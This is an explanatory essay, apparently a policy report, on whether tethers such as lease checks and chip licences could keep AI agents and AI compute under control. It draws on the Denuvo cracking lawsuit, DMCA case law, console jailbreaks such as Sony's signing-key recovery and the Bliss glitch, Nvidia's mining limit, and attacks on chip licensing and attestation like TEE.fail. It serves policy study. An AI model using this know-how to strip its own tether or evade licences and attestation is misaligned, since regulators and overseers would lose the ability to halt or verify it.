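The case against ElcomSoft, a Russian software company, was an early criminal test of section 1201. ElcomSoft sold a program that removed the restrictions from Adobe's e-books. The FBI arrested one of its programmers, Dmitry Sklyarov, in July 2001, after he described the work at a conference in Las Vegas. Prosecutors later agreed to drop the charges against him in return for his testimony, and tried the company instead.

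In December 2002 a jury acquitted ElcomSoft. The foreman told reporters that the jurors thought the program was illegal but didn't believe the company had meant to break the law. But Sklyarov had already spent weeks in jail and months unable to go home, and programmers elsewhere had learned that work done lawfully in their own country could get them arrested on a trip to America.

In both cases the authorities could find the people they wanted. ElcomSoft sold its program under its own name, and the members of DrinkOrDie dealt with one another for years, so investigators who reached one member could look for the rest.

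### Denuvo's search for voices38

Denuvo had linked a Discord account, a Reddit account and seven Steam profiles to voices38, but it didn't know the person's real name. A lawsuit can't go far until the plaintiff has delivered the papers to the defendant, so Denuvo first asked the three platforms directly for help. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions* that Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam, refused to share user data without a legal order, and that Discord didn't reply.

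Denuvo then asked the court for subpoenas, legally binding demands for evidence. Its drafts contained 46 requests, including ones for payment histories and everything voices38 had posted on Reddit. On 8 October Judge Haywood Gilliam questioned why Denuvo needed so much private information to identify one person. He told the company either to adopt a narrow form of subpoena from another case or to justify each request (Frank, 2026, *Denuvo gegen Voices38*). Denuvo cut the list to nine requests, one for each account, and the judge approved them on 16 October.

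Denuvo dropped its demand for payment data and login records but still requested names, contact details, identity documents and IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. It said IP addresses might be the only reliable way to identify voices38, because the platforms ask new users for little information and don't check it.

Van der Sar describes what came back:

| Platform | Date of reply | What Denuvo received |
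|---|---|---|
| Discord | 23 October | One page about a deleted account, with no email address, phone number or IP address |
| Valve | 28 October | Records for all seven Steam accounts, with seven different email addresses and conflicting billing names |
| Reddit | 30 October | Eleven objections and no data |

In its objections, Reddit cited the First Amendment, which gives some protection to anonymous speech, and a federal law on the privacy of stored messages. Valve's records were the most useful, but they pointed to several countries, including Germany, Brazil, India, Kazakhstan and the United States. Two of the seven email addresses were with Russian providers.

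One of the Steam accounts looked more promising because it was created on 13 October 2025, the same day as the Discord account. Most of its logins came from IP addresses that Valve associates with Germany, but this is weak evidence of where voices38 lives, because anyone can route a connection through another country.

Somebody deleted that account on 16 October 2026, the day the judge approved the subpoenas. Denuvo told the court that the deletion suggests voices38 knows about the case, but voices38 had already responded to news of the lawsuit on Reddit in September, writing that "everything will continue as normal". Denuvo's complaint had also listed the Steam profiles a month before the subpoenas, which gave their owner warning. Valve still handed over records for the deleted account.

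In late November, Denuvo told the court that it had found neither a name nor an address, and asked for 90 more days to deliver the court papers. Plaintiffs in federal court normally have 90 days from filing. Denuvo filed on 14 September, so an extension would move its deadline from mid-December to about mid-March 2027.

The company plans to investigate the email providers and the internet companies behind the IP addresses. It is also considering investigating the cryptocurrency addresses published with the cracks and a private file-sharing site where voices38 distributes releases. Each of these steps needs further permission from the court or legal proceedings abroad. Denuvo had already traced some transactions to FixedFloat, a cryptocurrency exchange, but did not ask to subpoena it. Denuvo gave no reason, but FixedFloat doesn't require registration, so it may not have its customers' names.

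The case might help Denuvo even if it never identifies voices38. Van der Sar notes that if voices38 never appears and Denuvo wins by default, a court order would make it easier to have accounts and download links removed. Denuvo would first have to persuade the judge to let it deliver the court papers some other way, such as by email.

### Why one group stopped and voices38 continued

On 27 September, less than two weeks after Denuvo filed its complaint, news spread that DenuvOwO had disbanded. The group had released bypasses for more than 60 games. Denuvo had not named it in the lawsuit, but TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that a member cited legal action as a concern. CS.Rin, a large piracy forum, removed links to the group's releases.

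The evidence for the group's motive is second-hand, mostly a member's message that other people passed on. DenuvOwO may have had other reasons too, since Denuvo's 14-day check had blocked the bypass in some games and voices38's cracks were safer to use. But the timing fits the lawsuit much better than either.

Voices38 also released nothing for several weeks after the lawsuit, then resumed in October. Frank reports cracks of two Demon Slayer games that month. Voices38's original Reddit account disappeared, and a new one, spelled with a zero in place of the "o", announced the next crack in November.

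The law was the same for the group and voices38, so the difference probably lies in how likely each thought they were to be identified. Members of a group depend on each other to keep quiet, while voices38 seems to work alone and to have prepared for a search. Sobiraj thought it very unlikely that voices38 had given the platforms any real details, and nothing in their replies has contradicted this.

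Suing is much easier when the defendant is an established company. In 2019 Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips, sued AzurEngine, a start-up in San Diego. According to Midpage's *Synopsys Inc v AzurEngine Technologies* (2019), the software's phone-home checks showed AzurEngine using it thousands of times with counterfeit licence keys. Synopsys could identify AzurEngine from these checks, so it didn't need to ask Discord who the defendant was. AzurEngine replied that a Chinese partner had supposedly provided licensed access. Justia's *Synopsys, Inc v. AzurEngine Technologies, Inc et al* (2019) records that the judge granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues.

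An anonymous person is even harder to sue if they live abroad. If voices38 lives in Germany, Denuvo could sue there, but it may not be allowed to use a name it obtained in America. TorrentFreak's *DMCA Subpoenas Can't Be Used for Foreign Piracy Lawsuits, Court Rules* describes how a California court stopped a Japanese publisher from suing abroad using an identity it had obtained through a DMCA subpoena. Denuvo's subpoena is of a different kind, so the ruling doesn't settle what Denuvo could do. If voices38 lives in a country that rarely cooperates with American courts, even knowing the right name might not help Denuvo much unless voices38 travelled abroad, as Sklyarov did.

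The end of DenuvOwO may still have helped Denuvo more than finding voices38 would have, because the group's bypasses often came out in the first days of sales, when piracy costs publishers most. The benefit will last only if nobody replaces the group. A forum user quoted by Sobiraj suspected that every DenuvOwO release included the bypass's source code, which would make it easy for others to continue the work.

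Digital Law Online, a guide to computer law, argues that bans on circumvention work by keeping tools away from non-technical people, not by stopping every tool. The removal of links from CS.Rin, for example, won't stop a determined user, but some players will give up if they can't find a download they trust. An operator who wants an AI agent without a tether is likely to search harder than someone who wants a free game.

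### Whether the law would protect a tether

Suppose a supplier sells an AI agent that stops unless the supplier's server renews its lease, and an operator removes this check. No court seems to have ruled on such a case, so any view on whether the removal is legal is an inference. Section 1201 covers locks that normally require a code or process from the copyright owner before anyone can access the work. The lease check fits this description if the supplier owns the copyright in the agent's program, whatever the supplier's reason for installing it.

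Some courts have been reluctant to apply the law to locks with other purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* discusses manufacturers accused of using the law to keep out competitors. In 2004 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Chamberlain, a maker of garage door openers, against a company that sold compatible remote controls. It held that the lock must have a reasonable connection to the rights copyright protects. The appeals court that covers California took the opposite view in a 2010 case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically. A supplier suing over a tether would therefore probably do better in California than in some other states.

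Section 1201 may also be hard to apply to agents built on open weights. In another 2004 case, the printer maker Lexmark sued over chips that let its printers accept other companies' cartridges. The appeals court held that Lexmark's lock did not control access to the printer's program, because anyone who bought a printer could read the program directly from its memory. By the same reasoning, a tether may not count as an access lock on a model that anyone can download without it. Copyright also may not protect model weights, since an automated process produces them. If it doesn't, section 1201 could protect only the program around the model.

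Circumvention means bypassing a lock without the copyright owner's permission. Common open licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow anyone to modify the code, so an operator who removed a tether from code under one of these licences would probably not be circumventing anything. Under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, anyone who distributes a program explicitly gives up the legal power to stop users from circumventing locks by exercising their rights under the licence. A supplier could write a licence that requires operators to keep the tether, but most people would not call that licence open source. An operator could also write a new agent program around the same open weights, with no tether to remove.

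For closed programs, the copyright owner decides what counts as permission, so a supplier could let a valued customer switch the tether off, and section 1201 would not protect the public. A regulator could not easily claim to be an injured person, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the operator acted for gain.

A separate legal duty could close these gaps by requiring operators to keep the tether, whatever the licence allows and whatever their motive. The US Clean Air Act already imposes a similar duty for vehicle emission controls. It forbids people to remove the controls, even from vehicles they own, or to sell parts meant to defeat them. But in 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that owners had removed the controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in about ten years, even though the trucks had number plates and registered owners.

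An operator who runs an agent on a private computer may have neither. A regulator looking for that person would, much like Denuvo, have a few account names and a list of companies to ask. The agent might leave more traces than a cracker does, because it may need to rent computing power, send email or make payments. These traces will identify the operator only if the companies providing these services have checked their customers' identities.

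## Locks built into graphics cards and consoles

Denuvo could not find the person who kept removing its lock, and it had no control over the PCs on which people removed it. A company that makes the hardware can instead build the lock into a chip that stores its own keys and runs only software the company has signed, so the owner does not fully control the machine.

Games consoles have had built-in locks since the early 2000s. In 2021 Nvidia added a similar lock to limit what people could do with its graphics cards, but undid it by mistake within weeks. The lowest layer of protection in Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, stayed intact until 2026.

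### How a chip can refuse its owner's software

When someone switches on a console, its processor first runs the boot ROM, a very small program that the factory built into the chip's circuits. Nobody can rewrite it. The boot ROM loads the next program from ordinary storage, checks the maker's signature on it, and stops if the signature is wrong. That program checks the next one the same way, and so on up to the game. Engineers call this secure boot. Much of what it checks is firmware, the software that operates a device's own hardware.

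The owner of an Android phone can replace the public key in an app because the key is data in a file. With secure boot, the first key (or a short fingerprint of it) is part of the chip, so an owner would have to alter the chip to replace the key.

The chip also contains fuses, microscopic links that it can burn once and never restore. The factory burns a different pattern into each chip to give it a unique secret key. The processor can decrypt data with this key without revealing the key to the programs it runs. If an owner moves the console's storage to another console, that console cannot read it because its key is different.

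Fuses can also stop owners from restoring older firmware. Old firmware still has a valid signature, so a signature check alone would accept a version with a flaw the maker has since fixed. An important update therefore burns another fuse, and the console then rejects any firmware numbered lower than its count of burnt fuses. A fuse is much like the tamper-proof bit that Goldwasser and colleagues needed to limit how often a program could run. A chip has a limited number of fuses, so a maker can burn one for an important update but not every time a game starts.

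These measures block most of the methods that crackers use on a PC. An attacker has to find a flaw in software that the maker signed, exploit a mistake in the signing, or physically disturb the chip while it runs its checks.

### Nvidia's limit on mining

In early 2021, gamers could not get graphics cards because people were buying them in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid for large amounts of repetitive calculation. Nvidia responded with the RTX 3060, a $329 card released that February, which detected Ethereum mining and halved its speed, as AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* explains. The limit reduced the card from about 50 million attempts per second at Ethereum's puzzle to about 25 million.

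Nvidia told reporters that the mining limit was "not just a driver thing", according to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*. An owner can easily install a different driver, but Nvidia said the limit also relied on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. Nvidia did not publish the details, but such a handshake is meant to let each part confirm that the others are genuine. Editing the driver to remove the limit would invalidate Nvidia's signature on it, and the card would not work normally with the edited driver.

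In March 2021 Nvidia released a driver for developers, version 470.05, that removed the RTX 3060's limit on Ethereum mining. The company admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", in a statement quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies. Wccftech reported that it removed the limit on only one card per machine, though, and professional miners usually ran several.

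A handshake that checks whether a driver comes from Nvidia would accept this one, because it did come from Nvidia. Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA attempts to close the stable door after the horse has bolted* nevertheless took the episode as evidence against the secure handshake. The leaked corporate key for Windows XP had also worked because it was genuine. Developers often need unrestricted versions of their software for testing, and any such version can unlock every device if it gets out with a valid signature.

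Blocking older versions can fix a mistake like this only on devices the maker can still change. Nvidia altered the RTX 3060 cards it shipped from mid-May 2021 to require a newer driver, and extended the limit to other cards in the range. Owners of earlier RTX 3060s could keep using the March driver.

Developers of mining programs then got around the newer limit without changing the card's firmware. The card could detect mining only from the pattern of work it was doing, so they changed that pattern to make detection less frequent. By August 2021, the program NBMiner was reaching about 70% of full speed this way. In May 2022 NiceHash, a company that runs a market for mining power, released software that reached 100%, and NBMiner did the same within days.

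The newer limit had therefore held completely for about three months and partly for a year. TechPowerUp thinks it did nothing to relieve the shortage, which ended only when cryptocurrency prices crashed and Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022. Nobody can observe how many cards miners would have bought without the limit, but simple arithmetic suggests why it might have had little effect even while it worked. Suppose an unrestricted card earns $6 a day and uses 50 cents of electricity (both figures are invented). It earns back its $329 price in 60 days, or in 132 days at half speed with the same electricity bill. A miner who expects prices to stay high for a year would buy the card either way.

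Nvidia's cards also had a harder task than consoles, which only have to check who signed a program. The cards had to detect what a program was for, as would an AI chip meant to block certain kinds of training.

### Broken consoles, from the Xbox 360 to the Switch 2

The table shows how long each console lasted before someone publicly ran unapproved programs with broad control of the machine.

| Console | Released | First broken | Time | Kind of fault |
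|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | Early 2007 | Just over a year | Software flaw, later physical interference |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | August 2010 | Under four years | Software flaw, then a signing mistake |
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | By 2016 | Two to three years | Software flaws |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | Early 2026 | Over twelve years | Physical interference |
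| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | 2022 | About two years | Software flaws |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | October 2026 | Sixteen months | Software flaw |

The Xbox 360's protection against copied games failed even sooner than the table suggests. In 2006 people altered the software inside its disc drive so that the drive reported copied discs as originals. The console could still block unsigned programs, but it accepted the drive's false report. Early in 2007 a researcher disclosed a flaw in the console's hypervisor that let unsigned programs run. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw in an update, and relied on fuses to stop updated consoles from returning to the vulnerable version.

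In 2011 hobbyists found a way to bypass the lock on updated consoles as well. A brief electrical pulse at the right moment made the processor accept a program that should have failed its check. The method didn't rely on a flaw in Microsoft's software, but each owner had to open the console and solder in a small chip.

No one released a permanent modification for the Xbox 360 that needs no soldering until October 2026. Rob (2026) reports in *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* that it exploits a timing fault during start-up and runs before the console's normal menu loads. It doesn't work on later models, whose hardware Microsoft had changed to remove the fault. An attack that needs soldering today may therefore need only downloaded software later, even if that takes fifteen years.

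In August 2010, a device that plugged into the PlayStation 3's USB port exploited a software flaw to run copied games. That December, a group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had also made a mathematical mistake, so the private key it used to sign software could be calculated from the signatures.

The signature method requires a new random number, $k$, for every signature. Each signature has two parts. The first, $r$, depends only on $k$. The second is $s = k^{-1}(z + rd)$, where $z$ is a number computed from the signed file and $d$ is the private key, with all arithmetic done modulo a fixed public number. Sony used the same $k$ every time. Two signatures on different files then have the same $r$, and subtracting one from the other gives

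$$k = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{s_1 - s_2}, \qquad d = \frac{s_1 k - z_1}{r}.$$

Anyone with two signed files could therefore calculate the private key and sign their own programs. Consoles accepted these programs as Sony's because the signatures were valid. Sony could sign its later software properly, but it could not replace the keys built into consoles it had already sold.

### The Xbox One's twelve years

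Microsoft designed the Xbox One on the assumption that its owner would attack it with tools. In the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019), a Microsoft engineer who worked on the console's security, described a custom chip built with AMD. The chip treats everything outside itself as untrusted, including data from the hard drive and even the console's working memory. Chen said that nobody had cracked either the Xbox One or the PlayStation 4 in almost six years. This was true of the Xbox One, but people had broken the PlayStation 4 by 2016, according to Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release*.

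Each layer of the Xbox One's software has its own protection, and the keys change between versions. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains that this stops someone who breaks one version from decrypting or running later updates and games. The boot ROM is the exception, since Microsoft can't replace it. Microsoft kept it very small, with about 19 kilobytes of executable code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. Microsoft also added random delays so an attacker could not easily predict when the chip would perform a given step.

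In 2024 two researchers released Collateral Damage, an attack on the part of the Xbox One and its successor that runs apps. De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* explains that owners could already run their own software in that part through an official developer mode, and that the attack did not allow piracy. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) records that Microsoft fixed the flaw and removed the app used to start the attack. The console's layered design limited the harm from a software flaw that might have given attackers full control of a simpler machine.

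The boot ROM was not broken until 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated an attack called Bliss at a conference. The attack briefly disturbs the chip's power supply at two precise moments during start-up. The first disturbance makes the chip skip the step that switches on its memory protection, and the second makes it run a program the attacker has chosen. Bliss gives the attacker control of every layer above the boot ROM, and no update can block it.

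Each disturbance works about 1% of the time, so both work together in about one attempt in 10,000. Making 10,000 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success and, at an illustrative rate of one per second, would take less than three hours. Finding the right settings took much longer, requiring millions of trial runs according to Semiconductor Engineering. TechSpot mentions speculation that somebody will build a modchip, a small added circuit that makes the attempts automatically. A modchip would be practical only if settings found on one console work on others.

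According to Kotaku, Bliss works only on the original 2013 model, and an owner must solder wires to the circuit board and remove components. The later Xbox One S and Xbox One X were still unbroken when Gaasedelen gave the talk. Microsoft had by then been selling the console's successor for more than five years, so the lock had outlasted the period when piracy could have cost the company much.

This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that every lock on an owner's machine is cracked quickly. A lock from a careful maker with its own chip resisted cracking far better than the software protections that Biddle and colleagues described in 2002.

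### Why it held for so long

One possible reason is that Microsoft could specify every part of the Xbox One, whereas Windows has to run on hardware from hundreds of manufacturers. That control allows a maker to build a strong lock, but the maker still has to avoid mistakes. Sony had the same freedom with the PlayStation 3 and still reused a random number. It also ordered custom AMD chips for the PlayStation 4 and PlayStation 5, and attackers broke both consoles through software flaws.

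Microsoft seems to have learned from its earlier consoles. TechSpot reports that the Xbox One's designers tried to remove the kind of external access that had allowed the reset attack on the Xbox 360. Gaasedelen could not use that attack and had to build new instruments to observe what the chip was doing.

Online play gives owners a reason not to modify their consoles, because console makers can ban modified machines from their networks and require the latest firmware before a machine connects. In late 2009 Microsoft banned as many as a million modified Xbox 360s, by press estimates, which suggests that many owners had accepted the risk. The threat of a ban probably affects how many people use an attack more than how soon somebody finds one, since a researcher can experiment on a spare console that never goes online.

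Kotaku reports another explanation, from the YouTuber Modern Vintage Gamer. The Xbox One's developer mode has let people install their own apps since 2016, including emulators (programs that imitate older consoles), so hobbyists who wanted only that had no need to break the console's security. The PlayStation 3's history seems to support this. Sony originally let owners install the Linux operating system, and attackers broke the console's security a few months after Sony withdrew that option in April 2010.

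On closer inspection, the PlayStation 3 also counts against the explanation. George Hotz, an American hacker, announced an attack on its hypervisor in January 2010, while older consoles could still run Linux, and the attack started from inside Linux. A lawful outlet for hobbyists can therefore give attackers a place to begin. Developer mode also can't explain the Xbox One's first two years or more, because the mode didn't exist yet, and it does nothing for the many people who want free games. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) describes PlayStation 5 owners pirating thousands of games.

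Perhaps too few people cared about breaking the Xbox One's locks, since the PlayStation 4 outsold it two to one and many of its games also came out on PC, where they were easier to copy. But Nintendo's Wii U sold fewer than 14 million units, far fewer than the Xbox One, and people were running their own software on it within about three years.

None of these explanations is enough alone. Most plausibly, Microsoft's design made the work exceptionally hard, while weak demand and developer mode reduced the number of skilled people willing to do it. Denuvo had also benefited from a scarcity of attackers. If this account is right, an equally good lock on something more valuable would probably not last twelve years.

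### Opening one machine or all of them

An attack that requires each owner to open a machine spreads slowly, even after everyone knows how it works, whereas one that needs only software can spread as a file. In late September 2026, for example, hackers released Relapse, a jailbreak (a way to remove a maker's restrictions on a device) that worked on most versions of the PlayStation 5's firmware. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reports that the jailbreak took less than a minute per console and that most of the consoles then in shops were vulnerable.

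Suppose soldering a modchip into a console takes a skilled person two hours (an invented figure). Modifying 1,000 consoles would then take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Modifying them with Relapse would take less than 17 hours in total, and the owners could do it themselves at the same time.

However, a maker can often fix a software flaw. Relapse did not work on firmware 14.00, which Sony had released about two weeks earlier. In October, Antipov (2026), in *PS5 снова взломали. Последняя прошивка продержалась меньше трёх недель*, reported that the newest firmware had been hacked less than three weeks after its release, although attackers could not yet extract protected game files from it. Sony responded with version 14.20. Harper (2026), in *Sony Patches PS5 Again As GTA 6 Piracy Fears Put Jailbreaks*, reported that within hours somebody had run unapproved code on that version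 too, but only with the limited permissions of an ordinary app.

Nintendo fixed the flaw in its Switch 2 more decisively. On 22 October 2026 the security researcher Sammy Hajhamid announced a jailbreak made with the help of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The jailbreak started from a game sold in Nintendo's shop and stopped working whenever the console lost power. Doolan (2026) reports in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* that the game disappeared from the shop and that an update fixed the flaw on 10 November, 19 days after the announcement. Owners who refuse such updates can keep their modified consoles, but they give up online play and many new games. An operator whose AI agent needs nothing from the hardware maker would lose much less by refusing updates.

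Barr thinks AI tools are one reason console jailbreaks became more common in 2026. AI can help an attacker find software flaws and write code to exploit them. It helps less with soldering a circuit board or measuring a chip's power supply, so physical protections may now hold up better than software ones. But the Xbox One's long record of resisting attacks comes almost entirely from a time when attackers didn't have these tools.

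An attack that needs a soldering iron can still produce something that other people can copy. The Bliss attack lets someone with one compromised Xbox One decrypt its firmware and games. An unmodified Xbox One would still not run altered copies, but anybody could study the decrypted files or use them in an emulator on a PC. Breaking one chip is enough to release a secret that is the same everywhere, while breaking a lock that only controls what its own chip may run affects only that chip.

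How well a tether works also depends on how many machines an operator needs. A company removing chip-level locks from 10,000 processors would have to employ many people and keep them quiet. An operator who wants to run one agent may only need to unlock one machine, or buy one that someone else has unlocked.

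## Licences for AI chips and locks on model weights

Some researchers want to control AI with chip-level locks like those in games consoles. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised processors called AI chips. If every chip needed a current licence to work, a regulator could halt a dangerous project by refusing to renew its licences. Other researchers have tried to lock the model itself, which consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A good lock would make copied weights useless to anyone without the owner's permission.

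### How offline licensing works

Under offline licensing, an AI chip works only while it holds a signed licence, which it can check without a network connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a chipmaker could add to existing chips through a firmware update.

Each licence is a small file containing the identifier of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles (the basic steps in which a processor works). The regulator signs the file with a private key. The matching public key is part of the chip's firmware, so changing it would invalidate the chipmaker's signature on the firmware.

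When the chip starts, secure boot confirms that the firmware is genuine. The firmware then accepts a licence only if its signature is valid, its identifier matches the chip and its number is higher than any the chip has used before. The firmware records the number and adds the licence's allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops computing until its owner supplies another licence.

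Petrie's example licence allows $10^{15}$ cycles, which a chip running at an illustrative 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days. Even a data centre with no internet connection could comply, because the owner could email the identifiers of all its chips to the regulator and load the new licences by hand.

The hard part of Nvidia's mining limit was identifying what a program was for. A chip that counts cycles doesn't have to do this, so Petrie thought licensing would probably be simpler to build. Petrie's rough estimate was three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. Nvidia's documentation suggested that its H100 chip already had the necessary security features.

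In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe other things a chip could measure, such as energy, arithmetic operations or the data it exchanges with other chips. They also suggest that a chip without a licence could run at reduced capacity instead of stopping. For example, a limit on traffic between chips would hamper a large training run but hardly affect someone using a single chip.

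Through Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a precedent, Intel has sold licences that unlock certain functions of a processor. This shows that a company can run such a system commercially, but it provides little evidence about whether the lock would hold against a determined owner, because Intel's customers are mostly businesses, and one that evaded the lock would gain a few extra functions and risk trouble with an important supplier.

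### Why the permission has to expire

A regulator could leave chips running by default and send a stop signal if something went wrong. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that the chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block the signal. If the chip instead needs a licence that expires, an owner who cuts it off from the regulator only prevents the next licence from arriving, and the chip stops when the current one runs out. Petrie and colleagues call expiry the only reliable way to build a remote off switch.

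As with other leases, an innocent interruption in the supply of licences can stop the chip, so Petrie suggests storing several licences on each chip. But four spare eight-day licences would let an operator carry on for about a month after the regulator stopped issuing them. An owner could also save licences for later, because a licence measured in cycles doesn't run down while the chip is switched off. To prevent hoarding, the regulator could require proof that a chip had used its old licences before it received more. Licences that expire on a calendar date would also prevent hoarding, but only if the owner could not set back the chip's clock.

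Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious system called flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). It would seal the AI chip, its memory and a small supervising processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could require a licence for all work or only for certain kinds, such as very large training runs. It could also block the chip if the owner failed to install a firmware update every three months or so. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

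So much control over other people's computers could be abused. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest basic uses that no authority could withdraw, which might include doing any work on a small group of chips and running approved models. They argue that restricting small-scale computing is largely futile, because bad actors can nearly always find some unrestricted chips.

That concession matters for AI agents because an agent runs a finished model, which takes far fewer chips than training one. Rules of this kind could stop a company from training a dangerous new model but still let an operator with a few chips run an existing one. A chip licence would then be a poor tether for any agent that can run on a small machine.

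*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026) applies chip licences to agents. For each licence period, people affected by an agent contribute money or another currency to support or oppose it. Each side's score is $(\sum_j \sqrt{c_j})^2$, where $c_j$ is one person's contribution, so many small contributions count for more than one large contribution of the same total. Five supporters who contribute 4 units each score 100, while one objector who contributes 36 units scores 36. If the supporters win by a set margin, the agent can run and receives a signed allowance of computing, up to a safety limit that no amount of support can raise. If it loses support, it gets no allowance for the next period.

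Chandra and colleagues exclude agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm, and they think the main unsolved problem is that an agent might manipulate its voters. They also accept that a commercial platform may not adopt the scheme unless a regulator requires it. Even then, an operator could move the agent to a chip that needs no licence. O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers keep making more of these chips.

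### How an owner might attack the licence

Petrie lists eight kinds of attack, many of which resemble attacks on ordinary software. An owner might load altered firmware, use one licence on many chips, or use the same licence repeatedly. Secure boot and a permanent identifier deal with the first two fairly well. To prevent repeated use, the chip needs a record of used licences that its owner cannot restore to an earlier state.

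Fuses could provide that record, but Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip burns one fuse per licence and has to last five years, each licence must cover at least 18 days on average with 100 fuses, or three months with 20. In Petrie's design the chip also loses the rest of its licence whenever it loses power, so every restart would use up another fuse. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a fresh random number each time it starts, much like the nonce in Google's Android service, and wait for a signed reply. This needs no stored record, but the regulator has to be available at every restart.

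A flawed firmware release would be as hard to undo as Nvidia's mistaken driver, because owners who had not installed a later version could exploit the flaw indefinitely. A leak of the regulator's private key would be worse, because anyone who had it could issue licences for every chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, such as two-thirds of an approved group, so that stealing one key would not be enough to issue licences.

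An owner could also attack the hardware, for instance by tampering with the wires that carry the meter's readings. Chips could compare several meters and cancel the licence if the readings differed, but Petrie considers this kind of tampering difficult to prevent in general. The main defence is that such attacks might need expensive equipment and could be hard to carry out reliably on thousands of chips. Petrie was judging chips that nobody had yet attacked in this way, so this is much weaker evidence than the twelve years for which the Xbox One withstood attacks.

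To see how much scale matters, suppose an attack destroys one chip in ten and each chip costs $30,000 (both figures are invented). A company that attacked 10,000 chips could expect to lose chips worth $30 million. An operator who attacked eight would have a 43% chance of losing none.

A sealed enclosure would make physical attacks harder, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alarms could disrupt honest users. If each chip's enclosure gave a false alarm once a century (again an invented rate), a data centre with 100,000 chips would have nearly three a day. Each false alarm could erase a device's keys in the middle of a training run.

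### Attacks on remote attestation

A regulator also needs to know that a chip is running the right firmware and has used its old licences. In these proposals the chip reports this through remote attestation, but anyone who extracts its signing key can fake the report.

In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech published an attack called TEE.fail that extracts such keys. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a processor that protects programs and data from the machine's other users, including its administrator. The researchers placed a small device between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted data passing between them. They could work out secret keys by matching encrypted values to the data those values represented.

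The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and the attack worked on both Intel and AMD processors. In some cases it recovered attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. The researchers also used extracted keys to bypass Nvidia's protection for AI chips, which let them run AI programs outside the protected environment while the machine still passed Nvidia's checks.

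SecurityWeek notes that an attacker needs physical access to the machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, adds that the attacker must also take control of the core of the operating system, and says the attack takes three minutes. These conditions are a real obstacle to a thief who wants a cloud customer's data, but an operator attacking their own machine meets both from the start.

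Intel (2025) replied that it had never designed the technology to resist physical attacks of this kind. It had said the same about WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks published a few weeks earlier that targeted machines with an older type of memory. Intel's position is reasonable for a product that protects customers in guarded data centres. But a regulator who wants to restrict what a machine's owner can do needs a product designed to resist physical attacks by the owner.

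Some attacks need no added hardware. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software-only attack on AMD's protected environment. According to the timeline, Google also found a weakness in February 2025 in how AMD processors checked signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. The weakness could allow an attacker to load malicious microcode.

TEE.fail strengthens the case for flexHEG's enclosure, which would contain the memory. Nobody could insert a recording device without opening the enclosure and risking the loss of the keys. The attack also weakens the case for any scheme that relies on the attestation of ordinary servers. But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that flexHEG still has several unsolved technical problems and that early versions may have to compromise on security.

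### American chip laws in late 2026

In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring companies to track exported AI chips, a much weaker measure than requiring a licence to run them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to detect chips smuggled to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to track chips under the bill: inspections, statements by the companies that hold the chips, and location signals from the chips.

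A location signal relies on how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server whose position the regulator knows. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner who extracted the chip's key could load it onto another device in a permitted country, which would then reply in place of the missing chip.

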